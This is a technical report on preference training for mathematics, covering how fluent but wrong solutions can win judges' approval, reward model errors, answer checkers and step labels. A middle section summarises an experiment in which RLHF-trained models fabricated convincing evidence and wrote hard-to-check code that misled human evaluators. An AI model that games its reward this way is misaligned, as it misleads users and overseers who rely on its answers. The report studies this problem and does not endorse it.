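# Preference-based training for correct rather than plausible mathematics

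## How preference training works and why it can reward plausible mathematics

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between its outputs. A developer takes a model that can already write fluent text, samples two answers to the same question, and asks a judge which is better. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user of a chat service, or another language model. Over many thousands of comparisons, training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer judges pick and less likely to give the kind they pass over. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used mainly to make models follow instructions and behave safely.

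Preference training needs a judge who can recognise the better of two answers, but not a definition of a good answer. This suits qualities such as tone, where the judge's opinion is nearly all that matters. A mathematical solution, however, is correct or incorrect regardless of the judge's opinion, and an incorrect one can still be well organised, confidently written and pleasant to read. In this report, a solution is plausible if it looks correct to the judge, whether or not it is. When the judge cannot tell a correct solution from a merely plausible one, the resulting comparisons train the model to confuse them too.

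### From comparisons to a trained model

The language model being trained is called the policy, written π(y|x), and it defines a probability distribution over outputs y for a problem x. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same problem, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the pairs are used to train a reward model, a second model that takes a problem and an output and returns a single score, r(x, y). The reward model is then used to train the policy.

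The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, connects the scores to the judge's choices:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between scores matter. If judges prefer a to b with probability p, the best-fitting gap is r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no term for correctness.

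The second stage adjusts the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over problems and the policy's own outputs, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The weight β sets the price of moving. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution:

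π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. For any two outputs, then, the optimal policy takes the starting odds and multiplies them by exp(score gap / β). Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) and the later GRPO approach this kind of optimum by trial and adjustment. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which rearranges the same solution so that the policy can learn from the pairs without a separate reward model. Since DPO starts from the same objective, errors in the pairs affect it too.

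### A worked example

Take one problem and two solutions. T is terse and correct. F is fluent, with a clear layout and a confident tone, and contains an error. A labeller who spots the error picks T, and a labeller who misses it picks F because F reads better. If labellers spot the error with probability d, they prefer T with probability d, and the learned gap is

r(T) − r(F) = ln(d / (1 − d))

At a detection rate of 60%, the gap is ln 1.5, or +0.405, in favour of the correct solution. At 40%, it is −0.405. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy shifts the odds by a factor of exp(4.05), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, so at 40% detection it shifts them about 57-fold towards the wrong solution. The table assumes that the starting model gives the two solutions equal probability and produces no others.

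| Detection rate | Learned gap, r(T) − r(F) | Probability of the correct solution after training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.405 | 98.3% |
| 55% | +0.201 | 88.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | −0.201 | 11.9% |
| 40% | −0.405 | 1.7% |

A modest difference in the labellers' skill determines whether the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The small β amplifies this difference. With β = 1, the odds would move only by a factor of 1.5, though still in the wrong direction. Collecting more labels of the same quality does not help, because a larger sample only estimates the −0.405 more precisely.

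The break-even point of 50% holds only if a labeller who misses the error always picks the fluent solution, F. If such a labeller picks F only 80% of the time, T wins with probability d + 0.2(1 − d), and break-even drops to a detection rate of 37.5%. Detection also varies with difficulty. If labellers catch most slips in school arithmetic but few in a long proof, the same labelling effort can improve a policy on easy problems while making it worse on hard ones.

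### Two separate causes

The problem in the example is the labels, which follow appearance whenever the labeller misses the error. Some evidence suggests that labels are less firmly grounded than the formulas imply. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports three experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that a choice presented as their own is not the one they made. Annotators did not detect that the researchers had swapped their preferences. Model judges relied on superficial cues. Reward models absorbed the resulting instability with no visible change in the standard metrics. A labeller who has located a false step presumably has a reason that would survive such a swap, but one who went by general impression may not.

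Terry Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, explained in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and emphasised the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. Labellers who still treat good writing as a sign of good mathematics will catch few of the fluent errors that language models produce.

The other cause is optimisation against a judge that is right most of the time. Training favours the highest-scoring outputs, which include a larger share of overrated ones than an ordinary sample does. Suppose a reward model has a 3% chance of scoring a wrong solution above the correct one. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 wrong solutions scores above the correct one is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Real errors cluster on particular problems, so the average would be lower, but searching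 more candidates still turns up one of the judge's mistakes more often.

Reward models can score incorrect solutions above correct ones even on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) compares several reward models' scores for generated solutions and reference solutions. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored an incorrect solution above the reference in 136 of 4,919 evaluations (2.76%), and the original version of a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model did so in more than 12%. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that the scores of correct and incorrect answers to the same problems overlap substantially. The study paired a random correct response with the highest-scoring incorrect one, and had to require that the correct response score at least 2 points higher to keep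 its test set clean. When a reward model relies on surface form, as many do, its mistakes will favour fluent solutions.

More skilled labellers fix labelling errors. The reward model can still make errors when every label is correct, because it learns from a finite number of labels and must generalise to other solutions. Testing it on a fixed set of solutions can miss these errors, since the policy goes on to produce outputs outside that set. A larger β limits the effect of both kinds of error, but the policy also learns less. Where the labels themselves favour wrong solutions, a larger β only slows the policy's movement towards them.

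### An early experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an often-cited experiment that tested whether a policy trained in this way also becomes better at convincing people. The experiment is now dated, and it used seven-billion-parameter models on reading and programming tasks rather than mathematics. It measured three things separately: whether an output was correct, whether a person working under a time limit approved it, and the automatic reward that stood in for that person during training.

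The reading task used questions from QuALITY about passages of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The policy chose one of two answers and argued for it. One reward model was trained on human judgments of such arguments, and another on general chat preferences. The programming task used algorithmic problems from APPS, with about 34 unit tests each. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. Human evaluators then judged the policy's outputs from before and after PPO training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question, and for the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. The evaluation used 250 questions from each task.

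In all three set-ups, approval rose but correctness barely did. In the table, the error rate is the share of all human verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that people accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Human approval | Human error rate | Human false positive rate |
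|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong options. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which evaluators found hard to read. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead in a further run, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose far less, which suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

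The claim that all this arose under a standard RLHF pipeline has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the forum LessWrong and as a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the code and reran part of the work. They found that in the reading task the reward model received the question, the options and the argument but not the passage, so it could not check the argument against the text. The policy received only the opening of the passage. In the LessWrong version, they used GPT-4o as a reader and estimated that this shortened text lacked the information needed to settle the question in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. When the policy cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, training can improve little except persuasiveness.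 In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code.

The critics first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, according to the ICLR blog post. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' statement that the missing text was entirely responsible, since changing the model or prompts stopped the decline even with the text still missing. They did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming training,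 and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

In a reply printed with the LessWrong version, the original researchers said they had left out the passage deliberately, to imitate judges who have no time to consult a long text, and noted that common training software also shortens inputs. They had not prompted the models to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. But their paper presents the pipeline as standard practice, and readers have to infer from an appendix table of training inputs that the passage was missing.

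The experiment therefore supports the claim that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people when the reward cannot reflect correctness. It is not known how often ordinary pipelines meet that condition. The programming result is the closer analogy to mathematics, because someone judging a written solution, like someone judging a program, has all the information but lacks the time or skill to check it. The critique also weakens this result the least, since the critics would be somewhat surprised if the shortened inputs explained most of it.

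### What comparisons leave out when the judge is always right

The problems described so far all come from a judge's mistakes. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) asked what can go wrong when the judge makes none. They start from the observation that a comparison shows which of two answers is better but not by how much.

One account of preference training treats a language model as a set of strategies acquired during its original training, together with a rule that assigns each query to a strategy. In this account, preference training changes only the assignment. The process therefore resembles an election in which the queries are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. Each query's ballot ranks the strategies by how well they would answer it. Earlier work had shown that standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule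 that gives each candidate points for its place in each voter's ranking.

Their smallest example has three queries and three strategies. The model cannot tell the queries apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The utilities below are one set of numbers that fits the example. With three strategies to rank, first place earns two points and second place earns one.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
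|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy C does the most good overall, but it doesn't rank first on any query, and Borda count selects A. C does slightly worse than A where A does well, but it avoids A's failure on the third query.

The general theorem applies to any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons. For each such pair, there is an objective on which the best policy reachable from the model outperforms the trained policy by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The proof relies on the fact that comparisons rank strategies without showing how much better one is than another. It fixes the rankings, runs the algorithm to get a policy, and then assigns high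 stakes to the queries whose top-ranked strategy that policy uses least. Because the rankings stay the same, the algorithm cannot adjust for these stakes.

The result assumes that training can redirect queries among existing strategies but cannot create new ones, and that the data consist only of orderings. It also assumes that queries far outnumber both the strategies and the internal categories into which the model sorts them, so the model cannot learn the best strategy for each query separately. The negative result is stronger because Zhao and colleagues grant the algorithm unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training. It is still a worst-case result. Some bad objective exists for every model, but the theorem does not show that mathematics is one.

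Noise in preference labels can in principle provide information that orderings lack about how much better one answer is than another. In the example above, the size of the reward gap came from how often labellers disagreed. Earlier theory showed that this can be enough if the frequency of disagreement depends on the difference in quality as the Bradley-Terry model specifies. Zhao and colleagues doubt that this condition holds for reasoning tasks. They also prove that under a variant in which the odds of preference follow the ratio of the utilities instead of the ratio of their exponentials, the bound grows with the full number of strategies.

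To connect the theory with mathematics, they looked at backtracking, where a solution stops to doubt or redo an earlier step. Backtracking resembles strategy C because it wastes effort on easy problems but helps solve some hard ones. They took 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from the general benchmark LiveBench, and sampled ten responses to each from Gemini 2.0 Flash. After discarding the wrong answers, they paired responses that backtracked with responses that did not, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them. On MATH, it chose the direct response 78% of the time under standard labelling instructions and 94% when simply asked for the better response. On LiveBench, the figures were 52% and 70%.

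Those pairs compared the shortest direct response with the longest backtracking one, so a preference for shorter responses could account for much of the gap. When the researchers used the shortest response of each kind, the preference on MATH fell but was still 72% and 78%. The judge was a model rather than a person, and nobody trained a policy on these preferences, so the test shows which kind of response such labels would encourage but not how much training on them would reduce accuracy.

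That push could lower accuracy. Suppose a direct strategy solves six of ten problems, and a backtracking strategy solves the same six and one more. A judge who always recognises a correct answer, but prefers the direct style when both answers are right or both are wrong, will favour the direct strategy on nine of the ten problems, even though it is less accurate.

Zhao and colleagues propose two remedies. Labellers can declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better, which works when each answer either succeeds or fails. Alternatively, they can supply some absolute scores. A result from voting theory indicates that very few scores are enough, because the number needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. The first remedy suits mathematics with checkable answers well. If the judge declares a tie on the nine problems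 where both strategies succeed or both fail, backtracking wins the only comparison left.

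## Labelling solutions as correct or incorrect

To declare a tie when two solutions both succeed or both fail, a judge must assess each solution separately. An outcome label marks the whole solution as correct or incorrect, usually based on whether its final answer matches a reference answer. A match shows only that the final answer is right, so step labels, which mark each step as correct or incorrect, are used to cover the reasoning.

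### Matching the answer with a program

An answer-matching program extracts the final answer from a solution, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the reference. It takes almost no compute to run once the reference answers exist. Many of its errors are false negatives, because the same answer can be written in many ways.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four of these programs by category of answer. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and recorded which versions each program rejected. These versions are correct by construction, so nobody has to judge whether a rejection was a mistake. She also made rewrites that changed the meaning, to test for false positives. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts.

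| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Cascade of exact, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions and similar forms (52%) |
| math-verify, default setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

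Difficult mathematical notation explains little of this. The two settings of math-verify, an open-source library, disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so anyone who reports labels from it should also report the setting. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer, but it crashed or otherwise gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers. A pipeline that counts a missing verdict as a rejection turns these into false negatives.

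The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. Because it tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. It accepted 16% of off-by-one answers overall, but that figure doesn't show the threshold. The tolerance makes sense for a measured length but not for a counting problem, where the answer must be exact.

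Xin scored each checker only on the categories she judged it was designed to handle, so the denominators differ, although she describes the inputs as identical. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two checkers change places. The rates also do not predict how many real solutions a checker will mislabel, since models add stray punctuation less often than the audit did. For real outputs, she cites a false negative rate near 38% from Cai and colleagues, which includes answers such as unreduced fractions.

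Labelling a correct solution as incorrect (a false negative) does more harm in preference data than losing one good example, because the solution may become the rejected half of a pair, and training would then steer the model away from it. Reading a sample of rejected answers before training takes little effort and helps find false negatives caused by formatting.

### Matching the answer with a model

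Normalising text is not enough when the answer is a matrix, a set or a piecewise function. Two correct formulas may order their factors differently or use different letters for an index. A language model can compare the two, but this requires one model call per answer.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, compared both kinds of checker on answers like these. They sampled 200 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model gave different verdicts, 100 in each direction. Two of eight annotators examined each case, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both agreed. The annotators' verdicts matched o3's in 94.05% of these cases and math-verify's in 5.95%. The open model GPT-OSS-120B matched the annotators in 95.24%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 92.26%.

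These are not overall error rates, because the sample contains only answers on which the two checkers disagreed. One checker had to be wrong each time, and cases where both made the same mistake are left out. The published precision and recall imply that math-verify made errors in both directions, rejecting 70 equivalent answers and accepting 88 that were not equivalent. Sending only math-verify's rejections to a model would therefore miss many of its errors on complex answers.

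The choice of checker also affected training. Aggarwal and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 13.3% on their tests, and trained it on two collections of problems. The answers in the first were mostly numerical, while those in the second, the Principia Collection, were all complex objects.

| Checker during training | Average after numerical problems | Average after complex objects |
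|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier (a small model trained to check answers) | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

A program did nearly as well as the large model on numerical answers, but the large model was far better on complex objects. Part of that advantage may exist because the collection's reference answers also came from GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers sampled eight answers per problem and kept a problem only if at least five agreed. A positive label therefore means only that a solution agrees with the model's majority answer, which can be wrong.

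### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect answer matcher will accept a solution whose errors cancel out or whose last line is a lucky guess. How many of the accepted solutions are unsound depends on how often the policy reasons validly. Let v be the share of samples with valid reasoning, and q the chance that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always gives the right answer, then

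unsound share of accepted solutions = (1 − v)q / (v + (1 − v)q)

| Valid reasoning (v) | Chance of a lucky answer (q) | Accepted solutions that are unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 66% |
| 5% | 25% (a guess among four options) | 83% |

In the second row, 50 of the 1,000 samples are valid solutions and 950 are invalid, but 95 of the invalid ones get the right answer. The checker accepts 145 solutions, and nearly two-thirds of them are invalid even though it compared every answer correctly. Among accepted solutions, invalid ones outnumber valid ones whenever v is below q / (1 + q), which is 9.1% at q = 10% and 20% at q = 25%. Outcome labels are therefore least reliable on problems the policy can barely solve, which are often the ones a developer most wants it to learn.

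Both quantities vary from problem to problem. A guess is much more likely to match a small whole number than a long algebraic expression, and a random guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people read a Qwen model's solutions that had correct answers, and found that flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems.

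Multiple-choice questions raise q, and not only through random guessing. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model it as

q = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the chance of choosing the correct option through flawed reasoning that is not random, such as eliminating obviously wrong options. With four options and pure guessing, q is 25%. If half the weight is on guessing and flawed elimination succeeds 60% of the time, q rises to 42.5%. At 5% valid reasoning, 89% of accepted solutions would then be unsound.

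Models choose the right option through flawed reasoning less often when questions have more or stronger distractors (incorrect options). Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 to identify such responses, and people verified its judgments. The responses fell from 24.1% to 9.5% of the total when questions had ten options instead of two. Separately, replacing weak distractors with ones that had fooled the model reduced them from 26.0% to 11.0%. The questions came from the general benchmark MMLU-Pro and a medical examination set, so the exact rates may not carry over to mathematics.

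Distractor quality mattered in training too. With two options per question, Qwen2-7B reached 47.0% when the distractor was the one most likely to mislead it and 39.9% when it was the least likely. Llama-3.1-8B reached 53.2% and 49.4%. A newly written distractor may restate the correct answer. An equivalence check caught this at least once for 222 of 5,000 medical questions. It could easily happen more often in mathematics, where the same quantity can be written in many forms.

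The alternative is to remove the options. In the medical experiments, keeping the options and improving the distractors gave better average scores than removing them, but four of the five tests were themselves multiple-choice. In mathematics, options can also help a model find the answer, since it can test each one against the problem and work backwards. Aggarwal and colleagues report that on mathematics and engineering questions from the benchmark SuperGPQA, o3's score fell from 69.1% with options to 57.2% without them, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 69.3% to 53.7%. Some drop is expected because guessing is harder without options, but a correct choice among options is still weaker evidence of a sound derivation than the same answer produced without them.

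### Human labels for each step

People can judge the reasoning directly. The best-known collection of such judgments is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. Labellers marked each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous. A neutral step might be valid but misleading, or a poor idea that contains no error. Users of the data can decide whether to count neutral steps as positive.

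The training labels stop at the first negative step, so for an incorrect solution they provide one fact that an outcome label does not, the location of the first mistake. When a problem has no easily checked answer, a labeller has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct, so marking its location adds little work.

If a solution has only positive labels, a person has read every step and found no error. This is much stronger evidence of correctness than a matching answer, but it depends on the labeller's ability to spot errors. These labels are also by far the most expensive kind, and few people are qualified to label advanced mathematics.

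All the solutions in OpenAI's PRM800K came from one generator based on GPT-4, so the mistakes may differ from those of another policy. The researchers mainly showed labellers solutions that had reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly. This concentrated the labellers' time on informative mistakes, but the dataset presumably contains few solutions that reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, which answer matching cannot catch. The dataset also includes 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, so anyone who trains on it should evaluate on the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues held back.

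### Estimating step labels by completing the solution

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) derived step labels from final answers. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model called the completer finish it several times, and counted how many of these completions, or rollouts, reached the reference answer. The step's soft label is the fraction that did, and its hard label is 1 if at least one did and 0 otherwise.

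Suppose a solution has four steps, the third contains a sign error, and the completer makes eight attempts from each step.

| Step | Successful completions | Soft label | Hard label | Actual status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | Correct |
| 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 | Correct |
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | Incorrect |
| 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | Follows from the error |

One completion recovered from the sign error, perhaps by redoing the calculation, so the hard label places the first mistake one step too late. The soft labels drop at step 3, but they are also below the maximum for the two correct steps.

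If each completion reaches the answer with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a positive hard label from N completions is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance that one completion succeeds | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

If a problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step, that step receives a negative label 66% of the time with eight completions. With the same number of completions, an incorrect step from which the completer reaches the right answer 10% of the time receives a positive label 57% of the time. With more completions, fewer correct steps on hard problems receive negative labels, but more incorrect steps receive positive ones.

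This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time at N = 4, and accuracy declined as N increased. At that rate, if label errors were independent, 47% of five-step solutions would have every step labelled correctly. The test conditions also favoured accurate labels, because GSM8K is easy and the completer had trained on the same questions. When they removed those questions from its training data, label quality fell markedly.

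The method needs no annotators, but it uses a lot of computing power. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight completions per step. If the solutions averaged six steps, that would be about 21 million completions. They still judged that the method cost much less than human labelling. It also needs a reference answer, so it can't be used for most proofs.

### Why judged labels did better

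Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team used a similar method on a larger scale, then tested whether the labels taught a model to find mistakes. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with eight rollouts per step and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge each step. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, and two more on Math-Shepherd and PRM800K. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first incorrect step or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model cannot do well by approving every solution.

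| Source of step labels | Training samples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | Average F1 over four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The comparison between Qwen's rollouts and the model judge is the cleanest because both labelled the same solutions. Rollouts produced the better result on school problems and a much worse one on olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues explain that a rollout estimates whether the completer will eventually succeed rather than whether the current step is correct. The completer may repair or ignore an incorrect step, and it may fail after a correct one. On Omni-MATH, the rollout-trained model recognised only 54.4% of the correct solutions, against 95.4%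 for the judge-trained model, as would be expected if rollouts had labelled many correct steps on hard problems as incorrect.

The human labels did best with the least data, but they covered different solutions, so the labelling may not explain all of the difference. A model judge will still mark some convincing but false arguments as correct.

Combining the two automatic methods helped. The team kept only the solutions for which rollouts and the judge gave the same location for the first error. About 40% remained, and a model trained on these matched the one trained on all the judged data. After this filtering, hard labels worked clearly better than soft ones. The most lenient rule, which counted a step as correct if at least one of eight rollouts succeeded, worked best, and performance fell as the required number of successes rose. A stricter rule catches more incorrect steps but also penalises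 more correct ones on problems that the completer often fails to solve.

Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking: their automatic labels outperformed PRM800K. They measured how often the reward model picked a solution with the right final answer, and their solutions came from models similar to the one they were scoring. The Qwen team's rollout labels also scored slightly higher on that kind of measure, at 65.9% against 65.3% for judged labels and 64.9% for human ones. Rollout labels predict final answers, so a test that scores only final answers favours them.

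### Choosing a source by type of problem

For a problem with a final answer, the sound procedure that takes the least work is to match the answer first and check the reasoning only in the solutions that pass. In the earlier example with 5% valid reasoning, this means reading 145 solutions instead of 1,000. If a judge then catches 80% of the unsound solutions and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, about 19 unsound and 47 or 48 sound solutions remain, and the unsound share falls from 66% to 29%. On such hard problems, even a fairly good judge leaves many bad labels, so it may be better to set the problem aside until the policy solves it more often.

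| Type of problem | Source of labels |
|---|---|
| Number or short expression, often solved by the policy | Answer-matching program, with a sample of its rejections read by hand |
| Number or short expression, rarely solved by the policy | The same program, then a judge of the steps for every accepted solution |
| Matrix, set, piecewise function or similar object | A strong model to match answers, tested first on disputed cases that people have labelled |
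| Multiple-choice question | Remove the options if the question makes sense without them; otherwise use strong distractors and judge the steps |
| Problem for which the location of the error matters | Rollouts and a model judge where they agree; human labels for the hardest problems and for testing the judge |
| Proof or other problem with no final answer | Human or model judgment of the steps, or a formal checker |

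Formal tools can also label steps in problems that do have answers. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) rewrites each step as a separate logical claim and checks it with Z3, an automatic logic solver. The label applies to the rewritten claim, so someone still has to check that the claim means the same as the original step.

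## Choosing which solutions to compare

Preference training raises the odds of the chosen solution over the rejected one, so a model can learn from any difference between them, not only correctness. If the chosen solutions also tend to be shorter or better laid out, the model can fit the data by favouring short, tidy solutions without learning any mathematics. Developers therefore still have to decide which solutions to pair, even when the solutions are correctly labelled.

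### Three rejected solutions to one problem

Suppose a developer needs a chosen and a rejected solution to the problem "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6?" The chosen solution is correct. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and the 8 multiples of 12 belong to both groups, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. The developer has three candidates for the rejected solution.

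| Rejected solution | What goes wrong | What the model can learn from the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| The same working and answer, but outside the required answer box | The answer-matching program finds no answer | To put the answer in the box |
| The same working, but with 25 + 16 − 8 = 31 | A slip in the arithmetic | To finish the calculation correctly |
| "Numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are divisible by 24. There are 4 of them, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 4 = 37." | A false rule, since 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24 | To count the overlap using the least common multiple instead of the product |

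The first rejected solution is mathematically correct, so the label is a false negative. A few such pairs may help if the policy keeps leaving out the box, but they contain no information about mathematics. The second pair helps train careful calculation. In the third pair, both solutions have the same layout and correct arithmetic, so the main difference is the false rule. Still, the model may learn only to prefer 12 to 24 in this problem. It needs similar pairs with other numbers before the general rule becomes the simplest explanation of the labels.

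### Matching length, format and style

Suppose the chosen solution is the shorter one in 90% of pairs. A reward model that used only length could fit those pairs with a score gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, in favour of the shorter solution. If the chosen solution is shorter in only half of the pairs, the best-fitting gap is zero, and length no longer helps predict which solution was chosen. The same reasoning applies to headings, boxed answers and a confident tone. A model trained to be brief may also abandon the backtracking that hard problems sometimes need.

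A simple way to match solutions is to sample several from the same policy, discard any that are cut off or lack a readable answer, and pair each correct solution with the incorrect one closest to it in length. The developer can then count how often the chosen solution is longer. A correct proof may be longer because it covers a case that the incorrect one misses, so the lengths need not match exactly.

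*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024), an early method, made rejected steps that closely matched correct ones. It split the worked solutions in the GSM8K training set into steps and replaced every digit in a step with a random one. A step such as 48/2 = 24 might become 91/7 = 30, with the wording and length unchanged. *PORT* also used weaker language models to write rejected steps. Because weak models sometimes write valid steps, it randomized the digits in these too.

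Falcon2-11B scored 54.66% on GSM8K originally and 55.43% after fine-tuning on the correct steps alone. After DPO on pairs of correct and rejected steps, it scored 58.91% when the rejected steps were corrupted copies of the correct ones, 56.10% when they came from Llama-7B and 53.68% when they came from Gemma-2B. Both methods put random digits in the rejected steps, but the weak models' steps also differed in wording. Their lower scores may mean that differences in wording distract from the mathematics, although the weak models' steps differed in content as well. Training against random digits can help a model copy numbers and calculate accurately, but such crude errors are unlikely to help it recognise a false theorem.

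### Generating plausible wrong solutions

Wrong solutions like the third one in the example are hard to produce because each step has to look reasonable even though the whole is wrong. A model that reasons coherently tends to reach the right answer, while one that aims for a wrong answer tends to make an obvious mistake in the argument. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to produce such solutions.

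They first trained a reward model to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then used GRPO to train a generator, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the usual goal reversed:

- Correct format, wrong answer: reward = 1 + λ_r·R + λ_c·C
- Correct format, right answer: reward = λ_c·C
- Wrong format: reward = −1

R is the reward model's score, and C is another model's rating of whether the reasoning is relevant, consistent and readable. Both range from 0 to 1, and the two λ values are their weights. The extra 1 favours wrong answers, R and C favour coherent arguments, and the penalty stops the generator from counting as wrong just by leaving out the answer box.

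The reward model scored the generated solutions much closer to correct ones than it scored ordinary wrong solutions. This is partly by design, since the generator was trained to get high scores from the same model. The kinds of error are more informative. An automatic annotator found mostly false facts, theorems and definitions in the generated solutions, and mostly faulty reasoning and premises in the ordinary wrong ones.

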